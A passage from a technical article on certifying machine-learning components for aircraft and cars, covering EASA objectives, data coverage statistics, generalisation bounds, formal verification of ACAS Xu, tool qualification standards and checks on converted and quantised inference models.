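The claim by Stefani and colleagues that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination is doubtful outside their simplified scenarios, because real intruder aircraft climb and descend. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is also risky, since a faulty network could advise a pilot to climb back into the other aircraft's path. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a covered cell shows only that someone tested the network there, not that it gave the right advice. Covering the inputs evenly also does not guarantee even coverage of the network's internal representation, in which very different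 inputs may end up close together.

### Comparing distributions

Representativeness is a statistical question. For a simple parameter such as time of day, EASA suggests goodness-of-fit tests, which compare the data with an expected distribution. Suppose traffic records imply that 1,000 approaches should include 600 around midday, 300 in the morning or afternoon and 100 near sunset, while the test set has 640, 310 and 50. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

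40²/600 + 10²/300 + 50²/100 = 28.

Random sampling would give a value above 6 only about one time in twenty, so the shortage of sunsets is unlikely to be chance.

The test assumes that images are independent, but successive frames from one approach are nearly identical. It also checks one parameter at a time, so a data set could have the right share of sunsets and the right share of haze without containing a single hazy sunset. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) therefore assesses representativeness and coverage of combinations separately. Engineers first compare the data with target distributions to find under-represented regions, then assess completeness.

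Defining the operating conditions is often the hardest part. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives them from data instead of specifying them first. This may help a team that has inherited a data set, but a data set will naturally cover conditions derived from it, so the team still needs independent evidence about real operations.

EASA lists further methods for complex data such as images, which single parameters describe too coarsely. One is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Reviewers plot every data point along two or three of these directions and look for gaps and dense clusters. The method is easy to use, but a gap may reflect an impossible combination of conditions, and a kind of weather that is missing from the data altogether may leave no visible gap. An evenly filled plot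 is a sign that the data are complete, but not that they are representative, since real conditions are rarely spread evenly.

Entropy measures how varied or unpredictable the content of a sample is. It can point to regions so complex that they probably need more examples, if the team calculates it from features that matter for the task. Similarity measures compare one data set with another, such as the training set with the test set. They can show that the two differ, but they can't detect a condition missing from both, such as snow.

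In 2020, EASA and Daedalean described the distribution discriminator, a framework for checking any method that assesses whether a data set belongs to the intended distribution. It treats the method as a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it belongs. The probability should be high for data sets that belong and low for those that do not. Testing this requires no labels, which saves a great deal of work, but the reliability of the result depends on how well the team selects unsuitable data sets.

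### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned MLEAP to test methods of this kind. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on the project, which also studied generalisation and robustness. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues describe in *MLEAP* how the team reviewed more than 80 references and then tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets. The team then moved to larger sets it knew well, including ROSE, a collection of plant images, and VoxCrim, a collection of speech recordings. Finally, it used aviation data: photographs of dents in aircraft, recordings of air traffic control, and numerical tables from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones.

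The methods gave usable information about tables and images but nothing helpful about numerical representations of speech. The team had identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and no method could isolate even a few of them. Galibert and colleagues call all the methods "fuzzy" and say they need rigorous expert analysis, though they rejected few outright. According to the full report, almost no tools exist specifically for these two properties, and research has covered classification reasonably well but transcription much less.

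EASA had already adopted this view in Issue 2, which drew on the project's interim results. Applicants must assess completeness case by case with several methods, which usually takes extensive expert work and judgement. EASA expected the final report to add criteria for how and when to use each method. The project delivered a grid for selecting methods, which it describes as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

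An assessor therefore has no score that settles whether the data cover the operating conditions, and two competent teams could judge the same data set differently. EASA advises setting the requirements for a technique before choosing it, which helps keep teams from picking a method because it happens to give a good result.

### Backgrounds and synthetic data

Assessing coverage has to depend mostly on judgement where no parameter describes the condition. EASA gives the example of image backgrounds, which nobody could codify completely. None of the landing system's eight parameters describes what surrounds the runway. Photographs from a single airport could therefore fill every possible cell, and the network might still mistake a straight road or a canal for a runway elsewhere.

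Random sampling covers surroundings such as roads and canals better than a longer list of parameters does. If the team picks airports at random from those where the system will operate, these features appear in the data in roughly their natural proportions, even if nobody listed them. The number of airports then matters more than the number of images, and the data may still lack unusual surroundings.

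Teams can also fill gaps with artificial data. DM-01 mentions altered copies of real images, such as rotated or flipped ones, and synthetic data from models or virtual sensors. Counting altered copies overstates how much they add. Ten rotated versions of one photograph put ten data points in a cell but still show one runway on one day. A flipped image shows the runway number in mirror writing, which a camera on an aircraft would not record.

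Synthetic images can show conditions that are too rare or dangerous to photograph, but a good result in simulated fog may not hold in real fog. EASA therefore prefers test sets of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which reproduce the results of an existing calculation. Their test sets may come entirely from a high-fidelity model, because that model supplies the correct answers. A landing system has no such reference, so its developers should report results on real and synthetic images separately to show the assessor which conditions they have tested only in simulation.

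## Showing that performance holds on inputs the model has not seen

Even a data set that covers the operating conditions well contains only a tiny share of the images a landing system will process in service. The applicant therefore has to argue that performance on the tested images will hold on untested ones. Under objective LM-04, EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", and under LM-14 the applicant later checks them on the test set.

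### The gap and the confidence

EASA defines the generalisation gap *G* as the distance between two average errors:

*G* = |*E*ₒᵤₜ − *E*ᵢₙ|

*E*ᵢₙ is the model's error on its training data and *E*ₒᵤₜ is the error to expect in operation. Nobody can measure *E*ₒᵤₜ in advance, so a bound takes the form of a probability:

P(*G* < ε) > 1 − δ

The gap tolerance ε is the largest gap the applicant will accept. The probability tolerance δ is the accepted chance that the bound is false, and 1 − δ is the confidence. Suppose ε = 0.02, δ = 0.001, and a network misplaces the runway in 1% of its training images. The applicant can then claim, with 99.9% confidence, that the network will misplace the runway in fewer than 3% of the images it processes in service.

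The 99.9% is the probability that randomly drawn data will give a true bound, not the share of flights that are safe. If a thousand teams each collected their own random data and computed a bound this way, at most about one would get a false bound, and that team would have no way of knowing. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a good model, since a network that is wrong on half its training images and half the images in service has a gap of zero.

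### Bounds based on the complexity of the model

Issue 2 prints one bound in full. It goes back to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971:

*G* < √( (*d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension of the model family. The VC dimension measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that its models can sort into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines on a sheet of paper can split three suitably placed points in every way, but they cannot do this for any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. The more examples a family can fit regardless of their labels, the weaker a low training error is as evidence of performance on new inputs. In neural networks, the VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights.

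With a dimension of one million and 99.9% confidence, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.83 |
| 100 million | 0.23 |
| 10 billion | 0.03 |

Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 0.83 is almost worthless. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples. Accepting lower confidence would not help, because ln(1/δ) is only about 7, while the other term in the numerator is in the hundreds of thousands or more. A million weights is also small for an image network.

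The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every model in the family and every possible distribution of inputs, including the worst. Real networks often generalise far better than the bound implies, but the formula does not account for this. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data, though it leaves room for tighter bounds.

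For each of its three aviation applications, the MLEAP team calculated four bounds on the gap between performance on training data and performance on unseen data. After training, the smallest bound was 15 for the network that finds dents in aircraft and 7 for the one that transcribes air traffic control speech. Both are too large to be informative about the actual gap. According to EASA's full report on the project, a tight bound would require more than a billion training examples.

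The bounds were informative only for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones, where they were between 0.008 and 0.1. They were informative there because the network has only about 13,000 parameters and its developers had a huge supply of training data. ACAS Xu was the only application where the right answers were already known across the input range, since its network's whole task is to reproduce existing tables, which also supplied the training data.

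Even there, a small gap did not ensure the right command. The network estimates a cost for each possible command, and the system issues the one with the lowest cost. These costs are often close together. If the two lowest differ by 1%, errors of slightly more than 0.5% in opposite directions can swap their order, so a network with a tiny average error can still turn the drone the wrong way.

Galibert and colleagues also warn that some bounds based on norms, which measure the size of a network's weights, correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network with a better bound may do worse on new data. They recommend supplementing bounds with simulation, analysis of individual errors and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to put a range around each output, wide enough to contain the true value in, say, 95% of cases. It works for any model, but the 95% is an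 average over inputs like the held-out ones.

### Bounds from a held-out test set

EASA's alternative for the time being is a bound calculated from test results. The developers fix the model before they test it, so the flexibility of the model family no longer matters. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the true error can exceed the error measured on *n* independent test examples:

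*E*ₒᵤₜ − *E*ₜₑₛₜ < √( ln(1/δ) / (2*n*) )

For 10,000 test images and 99.9% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(6.9/20,000), or about 0.019. A network that fails on 1% of the test images therefore has a true error rate below 2.9%, whether it has 13,000 weights or a billion. This bound is conservative when errors are rare. If the network makes no errors on the 10,000 images, an exact calculation puts the true rate below 0.07% with the same confidence.

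This result is far more useful than the VC bound, but its main drawback is that it needs a large test set in addition to the training data. Halving the margin takes four times as many test images. Counting the errors also requires correct labels for these images. This makes LM-04 harder to meet for unsupervised learning, which works without labels, and is one reason EASA initially restricts that technique to components of low criticality.

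The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. If 10,000 frames come from 100 approaches, and the network tends to get either all or none of the frames in an approach right, the team has only about 100 independent examples. The margin then grows from 0.019 to 0.19.

Above all, the test data must be representative of the inputs the system will receive in operation. The Airbus speech model in the MLEAP project was trained only on recordings from French airports, and it coped less well with a wider range of accents. If the team had also tested it only on recordings from those airports, the bound would have been mathematically correct for French airports but would not have shown how well the model performed elsewhere. A larger sample from the same airports would not have helped, because the calculation assumes that the sample is representative.

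### How much failure-free testing can prove

A bound of 2.9%, or even 0.07%, is a long way from the failure rates that aviation requires. An error on one image is not the same as a system failure, since later images may correct it, so suppose instead that a team flies the whole system and counts failures. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). This drops to 5% when λ*T* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a target, the team needs failure-free hours equal to three divided by the target:

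| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

If one failure occurs during testing, the required hours rise from 3 divided by the target failure rate to about 4.7 divided by that rate. Retraining the network resets the count to zero unless the team can show that the earlier hours still apply to the new weights.

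This problem is older than machine learning in aircraft. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could establish such rates for software. Even models that extrapolate from the falling rate of bugs during testing still required an excessive amount of testing. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They pointed out that someone who knows only that a system has run for *T* hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another *T* hours without failing. They also doubted that experience with similar products or evidence of good development practice could provide the remaining confidence needed.

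Both papers were about conventional software, but the arithmetic is the same for a neural network.

The problem is less extreme for cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A commercial fleet of several thousand cars could do it much faster, but only after the decision to put them on the road.

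### Stability and robustness

An average error rate also leaves open whether a small change in an image could make a correct answer wrong. Three of EASA's objectives deal with sensitivity to change, each at a different point:

- Under LM-11, the applicant analyses the stability of the learning algorithm. The team might replace some training images, add labelling errors or start from different random weights, then check whether training still produces a similar model.
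- Under LM-12, the applicant verifies the stability of the trained model when its inputs fluctuate slightly, for example because of sensor noise. The tests must span the whole ODD, including its edges.
- Under LM-13, the applicant verifies robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow, inputs from outside the ODD and images that someone has altered to mislead the network.

Stability has a simple mathematical form. For an input *x* and every input *x*′ close to it,

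if ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < *r*, then ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ < *s*.

This means that if the input changes by less than *r*, the output changes by less than *s*. For a runway detector, *r* might be a few brightness levels per pixel and *s* a two-pixel shift in the reported runway corner. EASA expects the disturbance size to be representative of the ODD, so a team cannot pass by testing against less noise than the camera produces.

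The MLEAP team compared three ways of checking these properties. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops on altered data. They suit all three objectives and scale to large networks, but only sample the possible changes. Empirical methods, such as field trials and expert review of outputs, give less confidence, and Galibert and colleagues would consider them for low-criticality applications. Formal methods use mathematical proof to cover every input in a region. They suit trained models, but the team thought training algorithms were probably too large for them.

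Galibert and colleagues conclude from their experiments that applicants can meet EASA's stability and robustness objectives in practice, preferably by combining methods. Numalis, one of the project's three partners, sells a formal verification tool, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The partners nevertheless openly acknowledged the main weakness of formal methods, which is that most of the proofs are local. Each local proof covers only the immediate surroundings of one input, so even a thousand of them leave the inputs between those regions unverified.

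### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test can do. Consider a network with one input *x* and two neurons, whose output is

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1).

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* is never negative when *x* is between 0 and 2. The quick method is to calculate each neuron's range separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so *y* must lie between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove that *y* is never negative, because the method ignores that both neurons receive the same *x*.

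The engineer can show that the output *y* is never negative by splitting the range of *x* at 1, where the second neuron switches on. Below 1, the second neuron gives zero and *y* equals *x*. Above 1, *y* equals *x* − (*x* − 1), which is always 1.

Verification tools combine these two steps, first computing rough limits and then splitting cases where the limits are too loose. Each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. A tool therefore has to rule out nearly all of them without examining them one by one.

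Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this for a realistic aviation function in *Reluplex* (2017), using prototype networks for ACAS Xu. The original system looks up its advice in about two gigabytes of tables. Researchers had trained 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, to reproduce the tables in a few megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible commands (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

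The researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should have. One requires the score for "no turn" to stay at or below 1,500 whenever an intruder is more than about 56,000 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone is flying at 1,145 feet per second or faster. Another requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. For each property, the tool searched for an input that broke it. If the search ended without finding one, that proved the property for every input it covers.

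Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks in the version researchers use today. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The tool proved many of the properties and found inputs that violated others. These violations were also useful because each one showed the developers a specific situation in which the network misbehaved.

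Three features of ACAS Xu made this possible. The networks were tiny. Their inputs were physical quantities, so an engineer could describe "a distant, slow intruder" with a few inequalities. And the tables defined correct behaviour, so the engineers knew what to require of the networks and could check their outputs against the tables. A runway detector has none of these advantages. Nobody can write inequalities on pixel values that hold for exactly those images that show a runway, so engineers cannot state the requirement in a form that a verifier could prove.

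The ten properties also did not show that the system prevents collisions, which is its purpose. Each concerns a single piece of advice, whereas a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move in response. Bak and Tran analysed the whole loop of advice and movement in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed every command instantly and an intruder that flew in a straight line, but still found encounters in which the drone followed the networks' advice and collided.

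### How large a network today's tools can handle

Verification has advanced a great deal since 2017. Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round. ACAS Xu is now one of the smaller problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each check. The others include:

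| Network | Parameters | What the tool tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties described above |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label of an image survives tiny changes to every pixel |
| Collins Aerospace's estimator of remaining component life | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays within limits, or moves in the expected direction, as sensor readings change |
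| Residual image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the image |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes ranging from one pixel to the whole image |

Tools attempt to verify networks of these sizes, but they do not succeed on every check. Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. A tool may be able to prove that altering one pixel cannot change the label a very large network assigns, yet fail on a much smaller network when every pixel can vary. The transformers are small because their designers cut the number of layers to make verification manageable, and these models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

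Networks trained specifically to be easy to verify give the best indication of the current limit. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 checks on six such classifiers, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per check. About 5% of the checks ran out of time, including 14% of those on one network.

One network labelled 83.5% of its 32-by-32-pixel test images correctly. When each pixel could vary by 2 steps on a brightness scale of 255, the tool could prove that the label was correct and stable for 66% of the images. Training a network for 8 steps of variation instead reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 57%, and the proofs covered 35%.

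This kind of proof is useful evidence for LM-12, because camera noise shifts pixels by a few steps. It contributes much less to LM-13, because snow on a runway changes thousands of pixels by far more than 8 steps, in patterns that no simple limit describes. In 2024 EASA called formal methods promising for robustness but limited to local evaluations, and the competition's image problems are still local two years later. An applicant can reasonably offer proofs as a main line of evidence for a function like ACAS Xu, which has a few physical inputs and a reference to compare against, but only as a supplement to testing for a camera-based function.

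An assessor also has to trust the verifier, which is a program and can have bugs. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers and deducts fifteen times as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. The verifier that came second in 2026 was built largely by an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, over two months.

Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers model exact arithmetic while computers round the result of each calculation. Ladner and colleagues therefore rerun every claimed violation on one fixed software version, and they acknowledge that borderline cases could give different results on another. An aircraft's computer may also round differently, so a property that holds for the trained model by a very narrow margin may fail once engineers have converted the model for flight.

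## Qualifying the training tools and verifying the deployed model

Most of the tests and proofs described so far concern the trained model, but the aircraft or car runs the inference model. An error in a conversion tool can change the model's behaviour after testing, and an error in the training framework, the software that calculated the weights, can damage the model before testing. Engineers can deal with such errors by qualifying the tool, which means showing that they can trust it for its task, or by checking what the tool produced.

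### How the model changes on its way to the vehicle

| Step | What engineers change | How the output can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | They turn the weights into constants and delete everything that only training needs | It should stay the same, unless a layer remains in training mode |
| Format conversion | They move the model's description into a format that the target computer accepts | The new format may define an operation slightly differently |
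| Pruning | They remove weights close to zero | Many small contributions disappear |
| Reduced precision | They store each weight in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32 | Every weight moves a little |
| Compilation | A compiler merges and reorders operations for speed | Rounding happens at different points |
| New hardware | An embedded processor replaces the training computers | Mathematical functions and the order of additions may differ |

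Engineers can rarely skip these steps. A network with 100 million weights takes up 400 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, but only 100 megabytes at 8 bits.

### Tool qualification in aviation and in cars

According to Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools, an aviation team must qualify an automated tool if it uses the tool to meet an objective of DO-178C and nobody verifies the output. Under DO-178C, the tool qualification level (TQL) depends on what the tool does and on the software's criticality, which ranges from level A (failure could be catastrophic) to level D. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the work for each TQL.

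| Criterion | Example | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the output becomes part of the airborne software, and the tool could insert an error | Code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: the tool could miss an error, and the team uses its result to drop or reduce other checks | Proof tool that replaces some tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could miss an error, but the team drops no other checks | Checker for coding rules | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

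*DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013), a guide to the standard, describes how the qualification work increases from TQL-5 to TQL-1. At TQL-5, the user mainly documents what the tool must do for the project and shows that it does so on the computers where the team will run it. TQL-4 adds requirements for every function in the tool, including those the project never uses, and tests based on those requirements. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise each outside component the tool relies on, such as routines for managing files or memory.

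Carmakers follow part 8 of ISO 26262, which also takes later checks into account. Engineers first rate the tool's impact as TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce nor hide an error in a safety-related part, and as TI2 otherwise. They then rate error detection. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, TD1 means high confidence in preventing or catching wrong output, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else.

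The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool rated TI1 or TD1 falls into TCL1 and needs no qualification. Any other tool falls into TCL2 if it is rated TD2 or TCL3 if it is rated TD3, and needs qualification in either case. Arm, which designs processors and supplies tools for them, generally puts a text editor in TCL1, a debugger in TCL2 and a compiler in TCL3.

Under both systems, the tool's user is responsible for qualifying it, and each qualification covers only one application (*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools*, 2021). A supplier can sell a kit of documents and tests to help, but cannot sell a tool that is already qualified for every application.

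### Applying the rules to a training framework

PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used training frameworks, meet criterion 1 because the weights they calculate become part of the airborne software, and a fault in the framework could make those weights wrong. The framework would therefore have to be qualified to TQL-3 for a level C function and TQL-4 for a level D function. Either would call for complete requirements for a large open-source program that many people keep changing and that depends on libraries from chip makers.

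Even a fully qualified training framework would provide less assurance about its output than a qualified compiler does. A compiler has to produce a program that does what the source code says, so its specification determines whether a given output is correct. A training framework only has to carry out an algorithm, and it can do so correctly and still produce a network that fails to detect runways because the data were poor or the run stopped too early.

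The automotive rules lead to a similar rating. Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, rates TensorFlow TI2 because the trained network goes into the car. If the team uses 500 images for training and 500 for testing, Guo chooses TD3 because so few images may not reveal a faulty model. Together, these ratings give TCL3. Guo argues that using many more images would change the TD3 rating to TD1 and remove the need for qualification.

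More test images help detect faults that affect many inputs. By the arithmetic of the previous section, 500 independent images without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.6%, and 50,000 show that it is below 0.006%. But some tool errors affect the test as much as the training. Suppose the framework's image loader swaps the red and blue channels. The network learns from swapped images and scores well on swapped test images, however many there are. In the car, another program loads the camera images correctly, so their colours differ from those the network was trained on. Only a test with the real camera and the real software around the network would catch this, so a high image count alone does not justify TD1.

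Tools that convert a finished model are easier to qualify because their output can be checked against the trained model. Pulsar2's *Functional Safety*, the documentation of a toolchain that compiles networks for embedded chips, rates the toolchain TI2, TD3 and TCL3, the same as Guo's first case. It bases the qualification on a test suite that covers all of the tool's requirements. Developers of a training framework could build a similar suite to test each mathematical operation, but not to test whether training produced a good model.

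Newer standards have not settled how to treat these tools. ISO states that PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI. Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800* says that the principles of ISO 26262 apply directly to tools that build AI, including training frameworks, though Validas sells tool qualification and benefits from that reading. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools in the draft of another standard, ISO 22440.

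### How much credit to claim from training

EASA's objective LM-03 lets the applicant avoid most of the work of qualifying the training tools. The applicant documents the credit sought from the training environment, meaning any part of the argument that depends on the environment having worked correctly, and qualifies the environment to that extent. An applicant who argues that the framework reliably produces safe networks has to qualify it, while one who treats the weights as if they came from an unknown source and relies only on later tests claims almost no credit. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the preferred approach is to rely on the training environment as little as possible.

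Teams often use the same framework to calculate test results, which makes it hard to claim no credit for it. If its scoring function counted a missed runway as correct, the framework would have failed as a verification tool, so at least criterion 3 applies. A team can avoid this by scoring the results with a small separate program, which is much easier to qualify at TQL-5 than the framework. The training error that goes into a VC bound also comes from the framework, which is another reason to prefer bounds from a held-out test set.

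In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA stated the general principle for AI-based tools that approved organisations use. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, if people rely on the output in a safety-related activity, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C already applies the same principle to conventional tools.

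Full verification is realistic when a simpler program can check the output against a definition of correctness. Wagner and Cofer studied an example in a 2017 NASA report on formal methods tools. A formal methods tool is large and hard to qualify, but it can write out its proof as a certificate. A much smaller program then checks the certificate step by step, and the team qualifies only the checker.

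Trained weights come with no certificate showing that they are correct. The nearest equivalent is the set of tables behind ACAS Xu, because engineers can compare the networks with every entry, leaving only the inputs between entries unchecked. Engineers can check a runway detector only on a sample of images. If it makes no errors on 10,000 images, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.07%, whether errors come from the data, the framework or a faulty memory chip in the training computer.

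The output of training therefore cannot be fully verified for a camera-based function. Testing can still replace tool qualification where an error rate of that size is acceptable, because it puts an upper bound on the combined error from all sources, but not where the requirement is one failure in a billion hours. Testing on samples also doesn't protect against a compromised framework. A network trained to misplace the runway whenever a certain symbol appears on the ground would pass every test in which the symbol is absent. A pre-trained model from an outside supplier carries the same risk.

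*Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending aviation's qualification criteria to tools for data management and training. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) instead reduces dependence on any one tool by using two networks to read airport signs. One person trained the first in MATLAB and another trained the second in Python, with images from two different flight simulators. A bug in one framework is therefore unlikely to produce the same wrong answer in both networks. The two could still share an error if both simulators draw signs more cleanly than they appear in real camera images.

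### What the implementation objectives require

Once the trained model has passed its tests, the applicant turns to objectives IMP-01 to IMP-11, which cover deploying it on the vehicle. Under IMP-01, the applicant writes requirements for conversion and optimisation, processing time, memory, and tolerances (how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's). Experts validate these requirements and the model description (IMP-02). The rule on derived requirements applies here too (IMP-03).

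The converted model's allowed deviation from the trained model has to fit within the margin between the trained model's error and the required limit. Suppose a landing system is allowed to misplace a runway corner by up to three pixels, and the trained model's largest error on the test set was 2.8. If the team allows the converted model to differ by half a pixel, its error could reach 3.3 pixels and break the requirement, even though each model passed its own check.

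Under IMP-04, the applicant also identifies the tools and computers used for each change and confirms that the change's effect stays within the tolerance. EASA's two examples of optimisations it allows at this stage are the choice of arithmetic, such as storing numbers with a fixed number of decimal places, and Winograd algorithms, which calculate the same result with fewer multiplications.

An optimisation that changes the model's behaviour goes back to the learning steps, under LM-06. EASA gives pruning and quantisation (the usual term for reduced precision) as examples. Quantisation is also a choice of arithmetic, so the boundary between optimisations that change behaviour and those that don't is not sharp. In practice, the classification depends on the tolerance, so applicants have a reason to set it generously and assessors should have reason to ask how it was chosen.

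### A worked example of reduced precision

Suppose a neuron's weights lie between −1 and 1, and engineers store each in eight bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values, which are about 0.0078 apart over this range. Rounding to the nearest value changes a weight by at most half that distance, or 0.0039.

Now let the neuron add up 1,000 inputs, each equal to +1 or −1 and multiplied by its weight. In the worst case, every weight moves by the full 0.0039 and every input has the sign that makes the errors add up:

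1,000 × 0.0039 = 3.9.

Usually most of the errors cancel. If they spread evenly between −0.0039 and 0.0039, each has a standard deviation of 0.0039/√3, or about 0.0023, and the error of the sum has a standard deviation of

√1,000 × 0.0023 ≈ 0.07.

The worst case is about 55 times as large as the typical one, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

Tests on random inputs would almost certainly miss anything close to the worst case. The rounding errors are fixed after conversion, and few weights move by the full amount, so the most harmful input shifts the sum by about 2 instead of 3.9. But that input is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of 1,000 signs. In 10,000 random tests, the largest error would probably be about 0.3, so every test would pass if the team had set its tolerance at 0.5.

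Camera images are not random patterns, so engineers cannot use this calculation to estimate how often a harmful image would occur in service. They can calculate the limit of about 2 by adding up the sizes of the 1,000 rounding errors. This limit holds for every input, but in a network with many layers such limits soon become too loose to be useful, as they did with the simple range method in the previous section.

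A fault in the conversion tool can also make the rare case normal. If the tool always rounds down instead of to the nearest value, the errors no longer cancel but average 0.0039 in the same direction, so an input of 1,000 values of +1 gives an error of about 3.9. Tests would probably find this fault quickly because it affects many ordinary inputs.

### Checking the inference model

Under IMP-05, the applicant applies the conventional software and hardware standards to the inference model. Under IMP-06, the applicant lists the properties that the model must keep and verifies that no transformation has harmed them. EASA expects this verification to need specific methods, such as formal proof.

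For IMP-06, the team has to compare the outputs of the trained model and the inference model image by image, because two models with the same overall score can fail on different images. If each model fails on 100 of 10,000 test images, both are 99% accurate. But if they fail on entirely different images, the conversion has changed the behaviour on 200 of them.

IMP-07 calls for an analysis of the differences between the training and verification platforms, including their mathematical libraries. The objective does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target computer. For image tests this is often the better choice, because it also covers errors from the converter and the compiler and takes little time. A computer that handles 30 images per second can process a million in just over nine hours. Testing on the target computer also provides evidence about the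 installed model, which the FAA prefers.

The applicant runs the test set (IMP-08), the stability tests (IMP-09) and the tests in adverse conditions (IMP-10) again on the inference model. For IMP-10, EASA suggests edge cases and inputs from outside the operating conditions, but not the adversarial inputs it suggests for the trained model. This is a weakness because reduced precision moves the boundaries between one answer and another, so the inference model may misclassify an adversarial image that the trained model classified correctly.

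The swapped colours would finally show up under IMP-11, when the applicant tests the whole constituent with the sensors connected. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the industry's draft standard also needs tests after integration, because engineers cannot verify that an implemented model is faithful to the trained one by examining each piece of software or hardware separately.

### Exchange formats and code generators

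Both the conversion and its verification depend on an exact description of what the model should calculate. Many developers use Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX), an open format that describes a network as a graph of standard operations. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), which presents a benchmark for automotive AI hardware, notes that public models usually come in PyTorch's format and are not always easy to convert to ONNX. The benchmark's developers thought the effort was worthwhile, partly because an ONNX graph does not change while it runs and can be adapted to many kinds of hardware.

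ONNX also keeps changing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 versions of the ONNX operation set by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. An update can change what an existing operation does, so a file is ambiguous without the version number of its operation set, and both tools have to interpret that version the same way.

A second problem concerns arithmetic. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) found that ONNX more or less defines the mathematical meaning of a model, but not what should happen when a result falls outside the range of the chosen number format. For example, an eight-bit signed number can be at most 127, so if a program adds 100 and 100, one implementation may stop at 127 while another wraps round to −56. If the description does not cover the case, an assessor could not call either result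 wrong. A working group called SONNX has begun to write a safety-related profile of ONNX with stricter definitions.

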